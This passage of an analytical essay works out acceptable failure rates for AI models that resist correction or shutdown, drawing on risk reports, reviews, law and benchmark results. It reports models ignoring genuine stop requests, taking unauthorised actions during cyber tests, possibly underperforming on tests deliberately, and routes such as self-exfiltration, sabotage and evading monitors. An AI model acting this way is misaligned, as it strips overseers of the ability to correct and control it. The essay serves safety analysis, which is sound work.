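Tests and drills can only show how often a model fails, so people still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable. The 1% yearly chance of failure in the earlier examples was an arbitrary target. A better method is to decide what chance of catastrophe people are prepared to tolerate, then calculate the acceptable failure rate from that.

### Working backwards from a tolerated risk

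Let *L* be the tolerated probability of a catastrophe in one year, *n* the number of critical demands in that year, and *C* the chance that failing one of them leads to a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes a year is *n* × *q* × *C*. Setting this equal to *L* gives

*q* = *L* / (*n* × *C*)

The model in the running example faces about 36.5 critical demands a year. Suppose the tolerated risk is one in a million a year, and that one critical failure in 100 leads to a catastrophe. Then

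*q* = 0.000001 / (36.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0000027

The new target is 2.7 failures per million critical demands, or 1 in 365,000. This is about 100 times stricter than the earlier target of 1 in 3,600, which limited the yearly chance of a critical failure to 1% without accounting for what happened after a failure. A model that exactly met the new target would fail a critical demand about once in 10,000 years.

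All three inputs are guesses, so it helps to see what happens when each is wrong by a factor of ten.

| Change to the assumptions | Required failure rate on critical demands |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 365,000 |
| Tolerated risk is 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 36,500 |
| Tolerated risk is 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 3.65 million |
| 3.65 critical demands a year | 1 in 36,500 |
| 365 critical demands a year | 1 in 3.65 million |
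| 1 failure in 1,000 leads to catastrophe | 1 in 36,500 |
| 1 failure in 10 leads to catastrophe | 1 in 3.65 million |
| All three changes that loosen the target | 1 in 365 |
| All three changes that tighten it | 1 in 365 million |

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a tenfold change in any input changes the target tenfold. The most important input is therefore *C*, the one people know least about. The tolerated risk is a choice, and operators can count critical demands once they agree on a definition. But nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often a failure leads to one. If reasonable people put *C* anywhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000, the required failure rate ranges from 1 in 3.65 million to 1 in 365.

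Using a single average for *C* can also miss most of the risk. Suppose only one of the year's critical demands could lead to a catastrophe, and failing it would cause one 36.5% of the time. The average *C* is still 1 in 100. If all of a model's failures fall on that one demand, the model can meet the target of 1 in 365,000 on average while failing that demand 1 time in 10,000. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then about 36 in a million, 36 times the limit. We should expect this pattern from a model that resists only when it has a lot to gain.

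The limit of one in a million a year also applies to only one model, and it counts only catastrophes that follow from correction failures. If ten companies each ran a model at the limit, the combined risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 1,000 over a century. If one in a million is the right limit for all AI together, the limit for each model would have to be much lower.

### Limits that people accept elsewhere

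Other industries have had to choose a value for *L*. Most of the examples below come from the essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer that MIRI published. The nuclear figure follows from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, under which reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. The flight software figure is the one Butler and Finelli used. The last column shows the failure rate the running example would need if each figure were the yearly limit on catastrophe. The comparison is rough because some figures apply to a mission or a flight and others to one person's risk.

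| Setting | Limit | Who bears the risk | Did they consent? | Required failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA crewed mission | 1 in 270 per mission | The crew | Yes, knowing the danger | 1 in 99 |
| Well-run US refinery | About 1 in 10,000 a year of a single death | Mostly workers | Broadly, by taking the job | 1 in 3,650 |
| First atomic bomb test | 3 in a million, once | Everyone on Earth | No | 1 in 122,000 |
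| Living near a US reactor | About 1 in 2 million a year | Neighbours | Only through their government | 1 in 730,000 |
| Flight software | 1 in a billion per ten-hour flight | Passengers and crew | They choose to fly, but can't inspect the software | 1 in 365 million |

The refinery figure is the highest risk from a single source that such companies routinely accept, and the engineer notes that it is close to an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. Astronauts accept far more risk. About 1% of crewed launches have failed, nearly three times NASA's limit, but everyone involved knows the danger and decides that the work is worth it. A company can't use that reasoning to justify a model that could harm people who have never used it.

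The acceptable failure rate depends on how many people are at risk, as well as on whether they consented. Refineries don't accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of poisoning a nearby city just because they accept the same chance of one death on site. As potential harm grows, engineers demand more layers of protection and a lower probability of failure, and mature industries don't start an operation if they can't guarantee the required level of safety. The same limit can't sensibly apply to a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people and one that kills everyone alive, because an annual limit of one in a million would mean 0.01 expected deaths a year in the first case and about 8,000 in the second.

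The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for a risk to everyone. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leading physicist on the project, decided to leave the project if the probability was above 3 in a million, even though the Nazis might then build a bomb first. Unlike AI developers, physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate the probability. If AI developers spread Compton's limit over ten years, the running example would need a failure rate of about 1 in 1.2 million.

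By contrast, the median AI expert in a 2023 survey put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on how the researchers asked. The MIRI essay very roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, the largest of these reductions together would still leave a risk of 50 in a million, about 17 times Compton's limit. The survey figure covers the whole field over an unspecified period, so it can't be compared directly with a limit for one model in one year, but a gap this large would remain under almost any conversion.

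Aviation shows how long it can take to reach such low rates. Barak notes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, a success rate of seven nines. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall a hundredfold. The permitted failure rate for flight software is about 60 times lower than the accident rate because software is only one of many things that can bring down an aircraft. AI developers probably don't have 50 years, and they can't judge success by one simple outcome such as a safe landing.

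### What Anthropic publishes in place of a number

MIRI's December 2025 essay distinguishes inherent risk, which a company would face if it took no precautions, from residual risk, which remains after its precautions. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk. Anthropic has since published unusually detailed assessments, but it gives its conclusions in words rather than numbers.

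Its *Risk Report* of August 2026 considers several threats. The one closest to correction failures is "misalignment in high-stakes settings", in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic lists eight ways this could lead to catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post that goes through the argument claim by claim, groups them into pairs:

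- A model could hold back effort on safety research, or sabotage it.
- It could help future misaligned models by planting hidden weaknesses in code, or by poisoning their training data.
- It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running undetected inside Anthropic.
- It could undermine research at other AI companies, or decisions in major governments.

The third pair most clearly involves evading correction. But any of the eight would also give a model a reason to resist being stopped.

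Anthropic calls misalignment known when it has reason to think the misalignment exists, and it divides unknown misalignment into two kinds. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs, so training and tests should normally reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. A model that accepts every routine correction but resists a few critical ones would count as context-dependent.

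For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This resembles the target formula, with the last two terms in place of *C*. The table shows Anthropic's judgements, following the LessWrong post.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share of harm that safeguards miss |
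|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Most of these ratings depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic relies on. If that is true, finding no sign of a hidden disposition is good evidence that there isn't one. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if the first is false. The evidence for the first claim comes largely from tests in which models were bad at reasoning without writing out their steps and at disguising their actions, but a model with strong covert capabilities might do badly on those tests deliberately.

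The argument that safeguards would work also depends on four steps. For reversible threats inside the company, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, that many of these would happen where Anthropic monitors, that Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and that it would then probably prevent the harm. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four hold 41% of the time. At 95% each, all four hold 81% of the time. People could call either 80% or 95% "likely", but at 95% the chance that at least one step fails is less than a third as high.

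#### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's claims together imply that the risk is very low, but it rated the risk as low because it had become less certain. It had rated the risk very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In April it judged the risk from its Mythos Preview model to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

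When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it kept the rating at low and attributed the added uncertainty to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. These include the break-ins to real organisations' systems that Anthropic found in its own records. Another incident occurred after the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published the August report.

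Changing the rating in response to bad news was right, but readers can't tell how much it changed. "Low" could mean 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in 100,000, and the two would lead to very different decisions about how much access to give a model. Readers also can't work out from the rating how often the model may fail to accept correction.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in a commentary on the report (2026), agrees that the overall risk is probably low but disputes several steps in the argument. He argues that context-dependent misalignment may be no less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, since it could appear when the model is confident it isn't in a test or has a lot to gain. He also objects that Anthropic relies on its monitoring to detect problems, yet its models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs and it found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Finally, he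 rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, because they rest on Anthropic's understanding of the model, which would be badly wrong if such a widespread fault had escaped notice.

The last objection seems the strongest. It is common-cause failure again, since the same mistaken belief about a model could make both the tests and the safeguards fail.

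Outside reviewers have begun to check these assessments. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Their organisation, METR, saw extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If experts with that much access can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, companies need to state in advance how they will measure it.

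### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that their overseers can halt them safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 9 requires companies to reduce the remaining risk until they can judge it acceptable. Neither article sets a maximum failure rate for the button or defines what is acceptable. High-risk systems include those for recruitment and credit scoring, and many general-purpose agents fall outside the category.

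The Act's separate obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate. Signatories must explain how they decide which risks are acceptable, but they choose the criteria themselves.

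US lawmakers have taken a similar approach. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, counts loss of control as a critical incident that developers must identify, respond to and report. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would direct the Department of Energy to evaluate how likely such incidents are. Its definition of loss of control covers any system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", so a single correction failure could qualify, even if it did little harm.

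Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that definitions of loss of control vary a great deal. For example, the EU code does not imply that people can never regain control, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* describes a situation with no clear path to regaining it. They propose three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop:

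- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as it could be, such as human extinction.

A regulator could set a different failure limit for each degree of severity, much as a refinery sets lower limits for accidents that would kill more people. An ignored stop order would then not have the same limit as the end of humanity. Separate limits would also show which failures count as critical.

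There is no international agreement on such limits yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents. For biological and chemical weapons, it lists "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" as a research priority, so experts still have to work them out.

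### Whether a number would help

#### False precision

A target of 2.7 in a million looks far more exact than the guesses behind it. Measurement may be even less reliable than the target. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as at an early stage, with no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught a model to do well on them. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even for the next few months.

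This is a good reason not to announce that a model has met such a target, but it doesn't justify doing without one. A target is a decision about how much failure to tolerate, and people can make that decision before they can measure a model's failure rate well.

Far more evidence is also needed to show that a system meets the target. Google DeepMind's 1,000 runs without a failure set an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate in that test, about 1,100 times the target. Even if those runs had represented critical demands perfectly, they would show only that the yearly risk of catastrophe in the running example was below about 1 in 900. Under these assumptions, the same evidence sounds much more reassuring when it is reported as no failures in 1,000 tests.

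A company could still misuse the formula by choosing convenient inputs. If it assumed that only one critical failure in 100,000 would lead to catastrophe, a failure rate of 1 in 365 would be low enough. The best protection is to publish all the inputs so that outsiders can dispute the one that most affects the result, since ratings in words would give them less to dispute.

#### Faults that are either present or absent

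Another objection is that correction failures are systematic, so an average of 1 in 365,000 describes neither a model with a hidden disposition to resist shutdown at critical moments nor a model without one. The first may fail nearly every time those moments arise, while the second may never fail for that reason.

The calculation still works if it uses the probability that the fault exists. Suppose that a model with the fault would resist all 36.5 critical corrections in a year, and that each failure has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. Such a model would have a 31% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. To keep the overall yearly risk below one in a million, the developer could accept no more than about a 1 in 300,000 chance that the model has the fault.

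If operators noticed the first failure and withdrew the model at once, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 31% to 1%. The developer could then be wrong in 1 of every 10,000 judgements and still meet the limit. That still requires far more confidence than people usually mean by a phrase such as "very unlikely". If "very unlikely" meant 1 in 100, the yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000 even with immediate withdrawal, which is 100 times the limit.

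The objection is right that a failure rate from repeated tests isn't enough, but accepting it makes the requirement harder to meet. It also shows why detecting failures is so valuable. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that detection matters more than prevention for the most dangerous uses, and quotes a former colleague who said that alarms protect houses from burglars better than locks do. Barak is mainly discussing people who misuse AI, but the same applies to a model that resists correction, unless its first failure is catastrophic.

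#### Rising stakes

A target that is strict enough today may be too loose next year. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak argues that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their specifications, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. In Barak's view, models are still far from the reliability and security that high-stakes uses require. The essay's graphs illustrate Barak's intuitions and don't plot data.

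Suppose that companies give a model more important work, doubling the number of critical demands each year, and that the chance of a failure leading to catastrophe also doubles each year. Under the formula, the required failure rate would then fall fourfold every year, reaching about 1 in 374 million after five years. If developers only halved the actual failure rate each year, the model would be 32 times more reliable after five years, but the yearly risk would have grown from one in a million to about 1 in 31,000.

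Barak considers it important good news that current models do not show very significant scheming or collusion, because this lets people use models to monitor other models. Such monitoring could keep *C* down as people become unable to supervise everything themselves. Barak warns that if models began to scheme, even measuring how well aligned they were would be hard. Barak also rejects the hope that an AI researcher will soon solve the problem, partly because companies will keep deploying AI in higher-stakes work while they wait.

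In the earlier essay, Barak wanted high-stakes systems to comply with their specifications to any number of nines of reliability, perhaps by spending more resources on safety as the requirement rises. Nobody knows how to do this yet. Meanwhile, operators can meet the target by reducing *n* and *C*. Suppose a developer can only show a failure rate of 1 in 3,650, which is 100 times too high. The model could still stay within the limit if operators cut its critical demands to 3.65 a year and arranged its work so that only one failure in 1,000 would lead to catastrophe.

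Stix and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, in which operators first decide whether a model's setting is high-stakes, then give it only the tools and permissions it needs. They expect ordinary malfunctions to continue even if researchers solve alignment, so a well-meaning model would need these limits too. The main difficulty is that models are often most valuable in the work where their failures would do the most damage, and companies have strong commercial incentives to give them more of that work.

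### The cost of obeying the wrong order

The discussion so far has treated obedience as safe, so a model could reach a failure rate of zero by stopping whenever anyone told it to, including an intruder. A developer therefore needs a second target, for how often a model accepts a stop or change it should have rejected.

Agents face this problem more than chatbots because they take in text from many sources. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that AI needs "robust compliance", meaning it should follow its specification even when an adversary supplies part of its input. A user who tricks a chatbot may get information that is already on the internet, while someone who tricks an agent could halt a company's payments or switch off its security monitoring.

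The same formula gives a target for false stops. Suppose that intruders try 1,000 times a year to stop a model during critical work, and that one successful attempt in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe. To keep the risk of catastrophe below one in a million a year, the model may obey at most 1 in 10,000 of these fake orders. In ShutdownMod, models had no way to check whether the orders were real, and seven models obeyed at least one fake order. Of those seven, even the most resistant, Fable 5, obeyed 1 of 32, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32.

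Which of those two models is safer depends on how often people send fake stop requests. In the Terminal-Bench sessions without a signature check, Gemini ignored 4% of genuine stop requests and Fable ignored 23%. Suppose, for illustration, that these rates held for critical work, where ignoring a genuine request costs $10 million and obeying a fake one costs $100,000.

| Fake orders a year | Expected yearly cost with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Expected yearly cost with Fable 5 |
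|---|---|---|
| 100 | $23 million | $84 million |
| 1,000 | $96 million | $87 million |
| 10,000 | $827 million | $115 million |

The more obedient model costs much less when fake orders are rare. The two models cost the same at about 890 fake orders a year, and above that the more suspicious model costs less. A company that compared them only by their correction failures would choose Gemini no matter how many fake orders it received.

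Developers don't have to accept this trade-off. Both models ignored far fewer genuine requests when they could verify a digital signature, and a forged order should fail the check. But a signature proves only that somebody used the right key. An intruder may have stolen it, or an authorised employee may have made a mistake.

A model that overrules people whenever it thinks they are wrong is not corrigible, so the model should not be the one to decide whether a signed order is a mistake. Barak concedes that an AI that sticks to its specification could not act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not treat it as a real attack. He would still have AI follow the rules and leave people to decide when to break them.

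People can reduce mistaken orders without giving the model a veto. They could require two employees to sign an order to halt a hospital's systems, or let the model ask once for confirmation if a short delay is safe. They can also make stopping less harmful, for instance by keeping a second system ready to take over. These measures take time and money, and a second signature could delay an emergency stop, so it would make sense to require one only where an unnecessary halt could do serious harm.

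In most other settings, operators can tolerate a higher rate of false stops than of correction failures. Somebody usually notices a false stop because the work halts. An agent that ignores a genuine order may carry on for hours before anyone realises.
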